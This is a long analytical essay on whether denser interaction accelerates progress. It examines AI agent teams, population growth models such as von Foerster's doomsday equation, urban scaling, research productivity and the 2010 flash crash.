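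Teams still helped when Kim, Gu and colleagues repeated the web research test with three newer models that they hadn't used to derive their rules. GPT-5.2 solved 45 per cent of the tasks alone and 48 per cent in its best team. Gemini 3.0 Pro went from 36 to 50 per cent, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34 to 48 per cent. The two models that did worse alone gained the most.

By late 2026 the leading models were more capable than any of these. If the 45 per cent rule holds, teams of the newer models should gain less on the old tests, because one agent can solve more of them. But people also give better models harder and longer jobs. A single agent may again fail at these more than half the time, and longer jobs may be easier to divide. The 45 per cent threshold therefore doesn't necessarily limit what teams of current models can do, though the work must still be divisible.

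### Debate inside a single model

An agent working alone may still argue with itself. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared two models trained to reason step by step before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models on 8,262 problems. The reasoning models asked and answered their own questions far more often, and they more often changed perspective and objected to their own earlier steps. These differences remained after controlling for text length. DeepSeek-R1 also showed this behavior more often on hard problems than on easy ones.

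Evans and colleagues cite this experiment. By itself, the comparison shows only that better reasoners write more conversationally. Another AI model also counted the "perspectives", and text that sounds like several people need not come from separate processes.

To test for a cause, Kim, Lai and colleagues altered the internal activity of a small model while it solved arithmetic puzzles, which involved making a target number from a few given numbers, such as 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. When they strengthened a feature associated with surprise in conversation, as in "Oh!", accuracy rose from 27 to 55 per cent. The model's text also contained more questions, disagreements and changes of approach.

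The intervention clearly improved reasoning, but debate may not be the reason. The model also checked its results against the target much more often, which a person can do alone without imagining an opponent. Kim, Lai and colleagues estimate that checking and similar habits account for only part of the gain, but that estimate assumes their statistical model has the right causes in the right order. They had also picked the surprise feature deliberately, and randomly chosen conversational features beat randomly chosen non-conversational ones by only about four percentage points. When they weakened the surprise feature, which made the text less conversational, accuracy fell by only about three points.

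Their training experiments are more convincing. They taught small models to imitate either dialogues or monologues that solved the same problems correctly, then rewarded the models for solving puzzles. After 40 steps, one model solved 38 per cent of the puzzles if it had started with dialogues and 28 per cent if it had started with monologues. The dialogue version of a second model reached 40 per cent after 150 steps, while the monologue version levelled off at about 18 per cent. Since both versions had seen the same problems with correct answers, the conversational form probably helped.

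A version of the first model without this preparation eventually caught up with the dialogue version, and became more conversational without being rewarded for it. This suggests that dialogue is a useful habit that tends to emerge from training anyway. All of these tests used models with three or eight billion parameters, which are very small by current standards, and mostly one kind of puzzle.

Even a strong result here would provide little evidence about interaction density, because the voices in the text share one memory and one goal and can exchange messages freely. Separate firms, or agents with different owners, have none of these advantages. The result fits better with the idea that disagreement and checking improve an answer wherever they occur.

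### Better results and faster improvement

None of these experiments shows that density makes progress accelerate, and most could not have shown it. They typically compare how well groups perform at two or three levels of connection over a short time, such as the roughly 36 minutes of the remedy game. If the dense group scores higher at the end, it may have improved faster throughout, jumped ahead once, or started better.

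A group that copies its best member can keep improving without accelerating. Suppose each generation of four people perfectly copies the best member of the previous generation, and their own attempts then vary around that level. Skill rises by a constant 1.03 standard deviations each generation. If the group instead started with two people and doubled every generation, the gains would grow from 0.56 to 1.03 to 1.42 to 1.77 standard deviations. Improvement would then accelerate, but skill would grow much more slowly than exponentially.

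If the standard deviation instead grows in proportion to skill, so that experts' attempts differ by a fixed percentage, a group of constant size improves exponentially and a growing group improves somewhat faster than exponentially. Fay and colleagues found that the variation among planes stayed about the same across generations, but they measured it only in groups that hardly improved, so their data can't show how variation changes as skill rises.

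The experiments also provide little evidence on whether density shortens decision loops. Derex and Boyd gave every player 25 seconds per trial, regardless of how many others the player could see. The AI teams took between 11 and 44 turns to do what one agent did in seven, although agents working in parallel can take several turns at once. Kim, Lai and colleagues come closest to measuring a rate, because they tracked accuracy throughout training. The dialogue version of their first model learned faster at the start, but its lead disappeared later.

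The designs mainly lack the feedback that Heylighen's argument relies on, in which innovations improve the medium that produces more innovations. A group that discovered a better remedy didn't get extra members, better connections or shorter trials as a result. An experiment on acceleration would need an open-ended task, several levels of density, and a way for groups to use their gains to add members or get faster tools. It would also have to run long enough to compare early and late rates of improvement. AI agents would be the easiest subjects, since they can work through thousands of rounds cheaply. But Kim, Gu and colleagues kept their models fixed, so a team's success on one task couldn't improve the underlying models for the next.

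## Population, cities and science: the historical record

Outside the laboratory, groups that improve often gain members or better tools. Better farming feeds more people, successful cities attract newcomers, and useful research attracts funding for more research. History therefore contains the long runs of feedback that the experiments lack, but nobody controlled the conditions, and many of the early figures are guesses.

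### An equation for doomsday

Crowding slows the growth of most animal populations. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they compete for food, and then their numbers level off. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot (1960) argued in *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, that people are different because they communicate. Von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, and Mora and Amiot were his students. In their view, animals that communicate poorly play a game in which one animal's gain is roughly another's loss, while people can form coalitions. They thought that once the links between people are strong enough, the whole population acts like one player against nature, and that a larger coalition may play better.

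They turned this idea into an assumption about the percentage growth rate:

growth rate = a × N^(1/k)

N is world population, a sets the overall pace, and a smaller k means that extra people speed up growth more. To find the constants, von Foerster and his students fitted 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best value of k was 0.99, which makes the growth rate almost exactly proportional to population. Growth is then hyperbolic, and the fitted curve is

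N = 179 billion / T^0.99

where T is the number of years left until population becomes infinite. The best-fitting date for that was Friday, 13 November 2026, with a margin of about five and a half years either way. It was also von Foerster's birthday, and Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, calls the choice of day a joke.

The table compares the curve with population figures from Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023) and the UN Population Division's *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024).

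| Year | Curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 0.58 | 0.6 |
| 1805 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster used the equation to show dramatically that any population whose growth keeps accelerating will run into trouble. He didn't expect the number of people to become infinite. On the predicted date, the world was gaining about 190,000 people a day.

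Communication is part of the paper's reasoning but isn't a variable in its equation, where N is the number of people. Anything else that made the growth rate rise in proportion to population would produce the same curve, so even a perfect fit couldn't have shown that coalitions were responsible.

### How the curve outlived the boom

The growth rate peaked at 2.3 per cent in 1963, three years after the paper appeared. Population fell below the curve only around 1993, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). It took that long because population had been above the curve, whose growth rate was at first much lower than the world's actual rate. The curve's growth rate in any year is 0.99 divided by T.

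| Year | Growth required by the curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 1972 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 1993 | 2.9% | about 1.5% |
| 2023 | 26% | 0.9% |

Until the mid-1970s, population pulled further ahead of the curve. In 1972 it was 3.73 billion, about 10 per cent above the curve. By the late 1970s the growth rate the curve required had passed 2 per cent while actual growth had dropped below 2 per cent, so the lead began to shrink. It disappeared about 15 years later, around 1993. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms, 2010) puts population still slightly ahead in 1994, which is as close an agreement as one could expect from two sets of estimates.

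During those years the equation appeared more reliable than it was. The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner plotted 1/N against time, which turns hyperbolic growth into a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. In *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* (1975), he saw no sign of levelling off in the data up to 1970, although the growth rate had been falling for seven years by then. In 1987 the cybernetician Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science* (listed in his *Papers on World Population*). The total was indeed ahead of schedule, but the feedback that produced it had already weakened.

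### Fewer deaths, then fewer births

The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right" (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026). Dean Spears, an economic demographer, told the magazine that the forecast misunderstood why the population was growing. Better food, sanitation and medicine were keeping more children alive, but people weren't having many more children than before.

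Falling death rates can raise population growth only as far as the birth rate. With 40 births a year per 1,000 people, a fall in annual deaths from 39 per 1,000 to 10 raises growth from 0.1 per cent to 3 per cent. Growth can't exceed 4 per cent even if nobody dies, and von Foerster's curve required 4 per cent by 2002. At that birth rate, the curve would have failed within a decade or so of when it actually did, even if families had not shrunk.

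Families got smaller instead. Parents tend to have fewer children once most children survive, and Popular Science also lists women's education and paid work, contraception and the move to cities as causes. The world's birth rate is now less than half what it was in 1960.

The doomsday paper recommended roughly this. It proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, that would hold families to slightly more than two children. It didn't explain how, and the historian Alan MacEachern wondered whether von Foerster had birth control or coercion in mind. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern found a clue in a letter that von Foerster kept until he died. A woman in Nova Scotia wrote to him in November 1960 that population would soon regulate itself if women could choose how many children to have. He replied that he agreed wholeheartedly.

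Falling fertility completed a negative feedback loop. The inventions that let population grow also improved survival, schooling and incomes, which led people to have fewer children and so slowed growth. Communication contributed to this feedback, since knowledge of contraception spreads from person to person just as knowledge of sanitation does. More communication can therefore speed up or slow down population growth, depending on what people learn from each other and what they want.

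This feedback does not hold fertility at a fixed level. Fertility fell towards two children per woman and in most countries kept falling. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimate that in 2026 world fertility is probably below the level that keeps population constant, for the first time in history. APN's *Рождаемость в мире впервые упала ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* (2026) reports that they found a downward trend in 219 of 236 countries and no sign of it stabilising in any of them. If the trend continues, population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056. The UN expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

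Yakovenko expects world population to peak in 2030, at 8.23 billion. He bases this on a formula that physicists use to keep two quantities from crossing, not on birth rates. The formula fits the data from 1700 to 2023 well, but that is again little evidence that it predicts the turning point correctly. Popular Science put the population at 8.3 billion in October 2026, already above the predicted maximum, and it is still growing. Part of the gap may come from his data, which run slightly below the UN's. Even so, growth would have to stop within about four years for the forecast to hold.

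### One long acceleration or several

Yakovenko's study is more useful on the distant past. Von Foerster and his students fitted one curve to two thousand years of population growth, but Yakovenko finds that it fits only the period from about 1700 to 2000. Between 10,000 and 3000 BC, population grew roughly exponentially and took about three thousand years to triple. It then grew super-exponentially, but so slowly that the curve for this period would give only 0.8 billion people today and a singularity in 3130. Around 1700, the number of people added each year rose to about four times what that earlier curve would have given.

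He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose linearly with population from 1700 to 2000. This relationship doesn't prove that fuel caused the population growth, since more people also burn more fuel. But if a new energy source can quadruple the strength of the feedback, counting only people and their contacts leaves out energy as an important factor.

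Michael Kremer, whose model Korotayev built on, defended the idea of a single long acceleration. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), he argued that feedback between population and technology should have kept the population growth rate proportional to population for most of history. We can calculate average growth rates from Equitable Growth's summary of the population figures he used.

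| Period | Population at the start (millions) | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 1000 BC | 4 | 0.03% |
| 1000 BC to AD 1 | 50 | 0.12% |
| AD 1 to 1000 | 170 | 0.04% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 265 | 0.09% |
| 1500 to 1750 | 425 | 0.21% |
| 1750 to 1850 | 720 | 0.51% |
| 1850 to 1900 | 1,200 | 0.81% |
| 1900 to 1950 | 1,800 | 0.66% |

Larger populations generally grew faster, but the pattern is loose. Growth was nearly three times as fast in the thousand years before Christ as in the thousand years after, when there were far more people. It also slowed in the early twentieth century, when two world wars and an influenza pandemic killed tens of millions. Between AD 1000 and 1850, the growth rate rose almost ninefold while population rose only about 4.5-fold, which fits Yakovenko's view that something besides population also changed.

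### Regions cut off from each other

Population and growth could be correlated because both rose over time for some other reason, so Kremer looked for places that had no contact with one another. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated Eurasia and Africa from the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Kremer assumed that larger regions started with more people, and compared the regions around 1500, as regular contact between the Old World and the New was beginning.

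Eurasia and Africa, the largest region, had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas, with about 0.4 people per square kilometre, had cities and farming. Australia, with about 0.03, had no cities and little that Europeans recognised as farming. Density estimates for Tasmania overlap with Australia's, but Tasmanians used fewer kinds of tools. The population of Flinders Island, which is far smaller than Tasmania, had died out thousands of years earlier.

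Kremer's theory predicts this order, and the comparison supports the idea that a larger pool of connected people accumulates more knowledge. But it has only five cases, and the places differed in other ways. Most of Australia is too dry for farming, and Jared Diamond has argued that Eurasia had more plants and animals that people could domesticate. The comparison is also between contact and no contact at all. Farmers in China and Spain shared some techniques that had taken centuries to cross Eurasia, so the region had a large population but very little interaction density.

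The quality of the data is also a problem. For dates before 10,000 BC, Kremer used three estimates by the ecologist Edward Deevey. Hanson (2000) points out that no peer-reviewed journal had published them and that Deevey cited no sources. For later dates, Kremer relied on an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane argues in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World for the Past Two Thousand Years* (2023) that many of the atlas's figures have little evidence behind them. If scholars fill gaps by assuming smooth growth, a smooth curve will fit the result.

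Poor data make it hard to tell a continuous acceleration from a few separate jumps. The economist Robin Hanson described the past as a series of exponential periods, in which the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people hunted, about every thousand years once they farmed, and about every 15 years after industry took off. Ben Garfinkel concluded in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the case for hyperbolic growth from the early data is weak. If growth came in jumps, change speeds up when people find a new way of living, and interaction may do little to accelerate it between jumps.

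### Larger cities

Cities make it possible to study density itself, with much better data. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, collected statistics for hundreds of cities, mainly in the United States, Europe and China. They fitted each quantity to the formula

total = constant × population^s

A city of two million people has twice as much of something as a city of one million if s is 1, and more than twice as much if s is above 1.

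| Quantity | s | Difference per person in a city twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| New patents, US | 1.27 | 21% more |
| Total wages, US | 1.12 | 9% more |
| New AIDS cases, US | 1.23 | 17% more |
| Serious crime, US | 1.16 | 12% more |
| Housing, US | 1.00 | no difference |
| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | 11% less |

Bettencourt and colleagues attribute the values above 1 to social interaction. If they are right, interaction increases infection and crime about as much as it increases wages, which fits a general rise in activity better than a general rise in capability. However, patents gain more than any other quantity in the table.

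They also found that people walk faster in larger cities, by about 6 per cent for each doubling of population. This is one of the few pieces of historical evidence that density speeds up behaviour, but walking speed is very different from the time people take to make a decision.

Their argument about growth is almost as well known as the statistics. A city spends part of its output on maintaining its present population and can use the rest to grow. If output rises faster than population, the surplus per person grows and the city's growth becomes hyperbolic, which would make its population infinite in a finite time. Resources run out before this singularity, so the city stagnates or collapses unless a major innovation starts a new cycle of growth. Each new cycle begins with a larger population and reaches its crisis sooner. With s at 1.15, a tenfold larger population shortens the time available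 by about 29 per cent, so major innovations must come ever faster.

This argument describes what growing cities would need, but not why anyone would supply the innovations in time. It also assumes that surplus output turns into more inhabitants, whereas people in rich cities often use it to live better or build less. Bettencourt and colleagues illustrate their cycles with New York's growth since 1790, which came in bursts. But the population within New York's city limits rose only from 7.9 million in 1950 to 8.8 million in 2020. This was far slower than hyperbolic growth, so there was no such growth for an innovation to interrupt.

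City size also has too small an effect to drive much acceleration by itself. At s = 1.15, a city must become about a hundred times larger to double its output per person. Output per person in rich countries has risen more than tenfold since 1800, and no city could grow enough to account for that. Size can make a city more productive than its neighbours, but most of the growth over time must come from things that large and small cities share.

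### Phone contacts

Until 2014, researchers had mostly inferred from larger cities' output that people there interact more densely. Schläpfer, Bettencourt and colleagues tested this in *The scaling of human interactions with city size* (2014), using mobile phone records from Portugal and landline records from Britain. In Portugal, the total number of contacts grew with city size with an exponent of s = 1.12, so people in a city twice as large had about 9 per cent more contacts each. People in Lisbon had about twice as many contacts as people in Lixa, a town of some 4,000 inhabitants, and spent more time on the phone.

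The chance that two of a person's contacts also called each other was about the same in towns and cities. People seem to build close groups wherever they live, and the groups are larger in cities. In a simulation on these networks, news spread faster in larger cities.

This is good evidence that density rises with city size, though slowly. It can't establish whether contacts make people productive, because salespeople and lawyers make many calls as part of their jobs, and those jobs are more common in large cities.

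### How solid is urban scaling?

The results depend partly on where a city's boundary is drawn. Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2015), in *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, drew thousands of boundaries for the cities of England and Wales, based on population density and commuting. For many quantities the scaling exponent s stayed close to 1, and for some it moved above or below 1 as the boundaries changed. If a boundary leaves out the suburbs, the city's output includes the work of commuters who live there, but its population doesn't include them.

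The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (2011) that plots of total output against population look impressive simply because big cities have more of everything. When he used output per person, city size explained little of the variation, and other formulas fitted as well as a power law. After he adjusted for the industries in each city, size had little remaining effect. This adjustment may hide part of the effect of size, since a large population could be the reason a city has specialised industries. Leitão, Miotto and colleagues tested 15 datasets for nonlinear scaling in *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (2016) and found that the result often depended on what they assumed about random differences between cities.

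Productive people also move to large cities. Keuschnigg, Mutgan and Hedström (2019), in *Urban scaling and the regional divide*, used Swedish population registers to separate the effect of this migration from the benefits of living there. They concluded that social interaction accounts for only about half of the extra wages in large cities. The rest reflects who lives where, and other cities lose most of what a city gains by attracting talented people.

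The most serious difficulty in using these studies as evidence about acceleration is that they mostly compare different cities at one time. Depersin and Barthelemy (2018), in *From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities*, followed traffic delays in 101 American cities for about three decades. As individual cities grew, their delays didn't change as comparisons between cities would suggest, and two cities of the same size could have very different delays because of their histories.

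Bettencourt and colleagues later replied that a single city's path mixes the effect of its own size with changes that affect the whole country. If national wages double while a city grows by 5 per cent, the rise in the city's wages doesn't measure the effect of its added population. This is a fair defence of the scaling law, but it also means that the law describes how cities differ within a country, not how fast the country as a whole improves.

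### When people lose contact

Events that suddenly reduce contact are a better test of whether interaction matters, because the people stay the same. In *Bar Talk*, Michael Andrews studied the bans on alcohol that American states imposed in the early twentieth century. The bans closed bars in counties that had allowed them, so people there lost places to meet. Over the next three years, patents in those counties fell by 8 to 18 per cent compared with counties that were already dry. Patenting later recovered as people found new places to meet, which suggests that the main cause was the loss of contact rather than alcohol.

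The First World War also separated scientists. Journals stopped circulating between the two sides, and a boycott kept German and Austrian scientists out of international conferences until the mid-1920s. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that scientists whose fields had depended on the best foreign research published less in leading journals and produced fewer ideas worthy of a Nobel Prize nomination.

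These cases support step 3, that activity adds up to capability, more strongly than the comparisons between cities do. Contact made people more inventive, and in both cases output dropped to a lower level when contact fell. However, neither case shows that the growth of output keeps speeding up as contact keeps rising. To test that, we need a field in which communication has improved for decades.

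### More researchers, less progress from each

Scientific research is an obvious test case. Since the 1930s, the number of researchers has grown enormously, and they have gained cheap flights, photocopiers, email and the web. If denser feedback strongly accelerated progress, each researcher should now achieve more than one did then.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found the reverse in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They defined research productivity as the percentage growth in some result divided by the number of researchers working towards it. They estimated the number of researchers from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. Their clearest case is the computer chip, where the number of transistors has grown by about 35 per cent a year for decades, doubling roughly every two years. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early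 1970s, so research productivity has fallen by nearly 7 per cent a year.

Across the American economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. The growth that research produces has therefore dropped to a little over half its earlier rate. Bloom and colleagues measured this growth by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and equipment don't account for. They also found that research productivity fell in medicine and in work to raise crop yields.

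Total progress can rise while productivity per researcher falls. If one researcher produces ten useful results a year and twenty researchers later produce one each, productivity has fallen by 90 per cent but the total has doubled. In the extreme case of chips, computing power grew exponentially and the amount added each year became vast, even as each researcher contributed a smaller percentage gain. But the percentage growth rate didn't rise, so growth was not super-exponential, and even keeping it exponential took ever more people.

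The same figures help estimate β, the term in Jones's growth equation that measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If doubling the number of researchers doubles what they achieve (λ = 1), β is about 0.2 for chips and about 3 for the whole economy. Progress would speed up after full automation only if λ were greater than β. On these estimates, fully automating chip research could easily set off an acceleration, but fully automating the whole economy's research couldn't do so through better ideas alone. The gap between the two values of β partly reflects how progress is measured, since a chip with a thousand times as many transistors isn't a thousand times as useful to its owner.

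Research productivity might have fallen further without email. The figures can't rule that out, but they do show that any benefit from denser contact was too small to offset whatever made progress harder.

### Disputes over the decline

Thomas Philippon (2022) argues in *Additive Growth* that economists are wrong to expect productivity to grow exponentially. In his data, total factor productivity rises by roughly constant amounts over long periods, not by constant percentages. If so, a falling percentage growth rate is normal and doesn't necessarily mean that researchers are failing. But if 23 times as many researchers add the same amount each year, each still adds far less than before. His account also weakens the case for acceleration, because growth by constant amounts is slower than exponential growth.

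Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025) offer a more direct challenge in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed patenting by American firms over 45 years and found that patents per researcher had risen, with little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents. The relationship between a firm's patents and its growth stayed fairly stable, and the slowdown was in growth unrelated to patenting.

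Firms may have learned to get more patents from the same invention, so patent counts don't reliably measure the number of ideas. But the finding is still a reason for caution in using economic growth to measure research. Growth can slow even if researchers become more inventive, because competition weakens or an ageing population spends more on services. If the finding is right, the obstacle also lies between having an idea and getting results from it, and a denser network of researchers wouldn't necessarily remove it.

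### Crowded fields

If research does get harder, one reason may be that ideas compete for attention. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects. As a field published more papers each year, citations became more concentrated on already famous papers. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received about 9 per cent of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, and about 17 per cent when it published 100,000. James Evans is also one of the researchers who predict a social intelligence explosion.

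The list of most-cited papers also changed more slowly in large fields. New papers were less likely to become classics, and those that did tended to become famous quickly rather than gradually. Chu and Evans think that researchers with too many papers to read rely on the ones everybody knows. New ideas arrive so fast that few get enough attention to compete.

This resembles the crowded screens of the meme model, except that here old papers keep their place and new ones disappear. It is probably the best historical evidence against the assumption that having more ideas always makes the next ones come faster. But citations measure attention, and researchers can keep citing an old paper because its method still works. They can also learn a lot from new papers that never become classics. Researchers in a field that publishes ten times as much may therefore still learn more in total each year,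 even if the field's canon hardly changes.

Studies of "disruptive" research have a similar problem. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, scored 45 million papers by whether later work cited them without also citing the papers they referenced. A high score suggests that a paper replaced earlier work. Average scores fell sharply between 1945 and 2010. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset artefacts are the hidden drivers of the declining disruptiveness in science*, attribute much of the fall to missing data. Papers whose references are missing from the database get the highest possible score, and these papers are more common in older records.

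Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers published each year stayed about the same while the total number of papers grew many times over. At face value, this means science has been producing major breaks with the past at a steady rate. But if Holst and colleagues are right that missing references inflated the early counts, the real number may have risen.

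## Markets, online attention and other fast-reacting systems

Financial markets show what can happen when feedback among decision-makers becomes both dense and very fast. Many firms run trading software in the same markets, and this software can respond to a price in milliseconds, whereas a scientist may wait months for a reply to a paper.

### Racing to be first

In 2010 the two most actively traded stock-index investments in America, the E-mini and SPY, both tracked the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. The E-mini is a futures contract traded in Chicago, and SPY is a fund whose shares trade on stock exchanges. When the E-mini rises, SPY should rise too, but it lags for an instant. Traders who sell the E-mini and buy SPY in that instant make an almost riskless profit, a practice called arbitrage.

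The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim measured how long these trading opportunities lasted. According to a Richmond Fed summary of their 2015 study, the median fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, halving about every 19 months. The opportunities were no less profitable in 2011 than in 2005.

Rivalry clearly shortened the feedback loops here, because the first firm to react takes the profit. That was not true for the allergy-drug retailers, and the slow ones did not speed up. Competition seems to force everyone to speed up mainly when only the fastest firm profits. That doesn't require a dense network, since two firms might compete on speed as hard as twenty.

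No one else seems to have gained much from the extra speed. Once prices in two markets agree within 97 milliseconds, making them agree within 7 milliseconds is worth almost nothing to someone saving for retirement. Automated trading may have brought other benefits, such as cheaper trades, but shorter arbitrage opportunities aren't evidence of them.

In a 2023 talk at the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Budish blamed the race on the design of the market. Exchanges process orders one at a time, so somebody is always first. He proposes that exchanges collect orders over a short interval and execute them together in an auction. If an exchange held an auction every tenth of a second, a firm would gain very little by arriving a millisecond before its rivals. The race would largely stop, even if just as many traders were still watching one another.

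### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a staff report by the futures and shares regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reconstructs the crash. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary.

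Investors were already nervous about Greek debt, and orders to buy the E-mini had dropped from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

| New York time | What happened to the E-mini |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had built up a holding of about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them, and the price falls by 3 per cent |
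| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders buy and sell over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls by another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange stops trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
| about 2:51 | The fund's program stops selling, with the price rising rapidly |

The fund's program was set to sell 9 per cent of the total number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. When high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster. This kind of selling accelerates on its own if each contract sold leads to more than about 11 contracts of trading in the next minute, because 9 per cent of 11 is about one. Like the booksellers' software, the program reacted to a number without checking what had produced it. High volume usually means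 that there are plenty of buyers, but here traders were reselling the same contracts to each other.

The fund had once made a sale of similar size using both manual trading and programs that took price into account. That time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. Investors who might have wanted cheap shares on 6 May couldn't respond quickly enough, or didn't dare to. The trouble came partly from having fast and slow feedback loops in the same market.

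In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues give more weight to the size of the sale. They examined every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before it, and found that high-frequency traders didn't change how they traded when prices fell. Over those four days, the short-term intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, or 8 per cent of what the fund wanted to sell. Their behaviour had been harmless earlier in the week, but they couldn't absorb such a large order. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants.

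A second crisis affected individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check the data for errors. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but when many paused together, hardly anyone was left to buy. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Much smaller crashes happen far more often. In 2013 the physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues reported 18,520 drops and spikes in American share prices between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds. They saw these as signs of an "ecology" of machines that react to one another too fast for people to take part.

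Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that a single market order produced the largest part of the price change in at least 60 per cent of these events. A market order is an instruction to trade immediately at whatever price is available. If sellers offer 100 shares at $10, 100 at $10.10 and 100 at $10.30, an order for 300 shares moves the price by 3 per cent before anyone has reacted. Feedback between machines may still explain many of the other events, but a very fast price change isn't by itself evidence of feedback.

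### Brakes

The five-second pause in trading on 6 May was negative feedback that the exchange had added on purpose. Many investors place stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, the last six points of the E-mini's fall took five milliseconds, as stop orders triggered the sale of about 400 contracts.

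The exchange's software halts trading when a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six points. During the halt, traders can place, change or cancel orders but cannot trade. An auction then sets a new starting price. On 6 May, trading resumed at 1,056.75 points, slightly above the low, and the price reached 1,097 within three minutes.

The five-second halt lasted about 700 times as long as the typical arbitrage opportunity in 2011. It gave programs time to reset and buyers time to place orders. Prices might have recovered without the halt, but the timing suggests that it helped.

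Regulators then introduced a rule that paused trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. America also had circuit breakers for the whole market. These did not trip on 6 May, but they halted trading four times in March 2020, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

This illustrates Heylighen's point about institutions, since a harmful interaction led people to write new rules. But the rules for individual shares came five weeks after the damage, and at first they covered only companies in the S&P 500. The firms' own pauses also show that trading halts have to be coordinated. One firm can limit its losses by pausing, but if all of them pause separately, prices fall further and set off more pauses.

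### How much trading responds to other trading?

Prices move when news arrives and when traders react to earlier price moves. In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012), Filimonov and Sornette tried to separate the two causes by fitting a Hawkes process to 24 million E-mini price changes from 1998 to 2010. The model's branching ratio is the share of price changes triggered by earlier ones.

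Filimonov and Sornette estimated n at about 0.3 until the middle of 2000, 0.6 by late 2002, and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. One outside event leads to an average of 1.4 price changes, counting the first, when n is 0.3, and four when n is 0.75. They link the increase in n to algorithmic trading, which spread over the same years. To check whether busier markets could explain the increase, they kept each day's number of price changes but scattered them at random times, and the increase did not appear.

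On 27 April 2010, prices fell sharply after a rating agency downgraded Greece's debt, and the estimated n stayed at its usual level. The flash crash nine days later was of similar size, but the estimated n rose from 0.72 to 0.95. At the height of the crash, the price changed 194 times in one second.

Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, analysed the same contract and found no long-term increase in n. Their estimates were close to 1 throughout 1998 to 2011.

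The two teams made different assumptions about how long a price change goes on triggering others. Filimonov and Sornette assumed that its influence fades exponentially, and they fitted the model to periods of 10 to 30 minutes. Hardiman and colleagues let the influence fade much more slowly, and fitted two months of trading at a time. In the simplest form of their model, the share of reactions that come later than time T is

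(shortest reaction time / T)^0.15

About 32 per cent of reactions come more than half an hour after the event if the shortest reaction takes one second, but only 12 per cent do if it takes a millisecond. An estimate of n that leaves out these later reactions would therefore rise from 0.68 to 0.88 as traders speed up, even if the true value stayed at 1.

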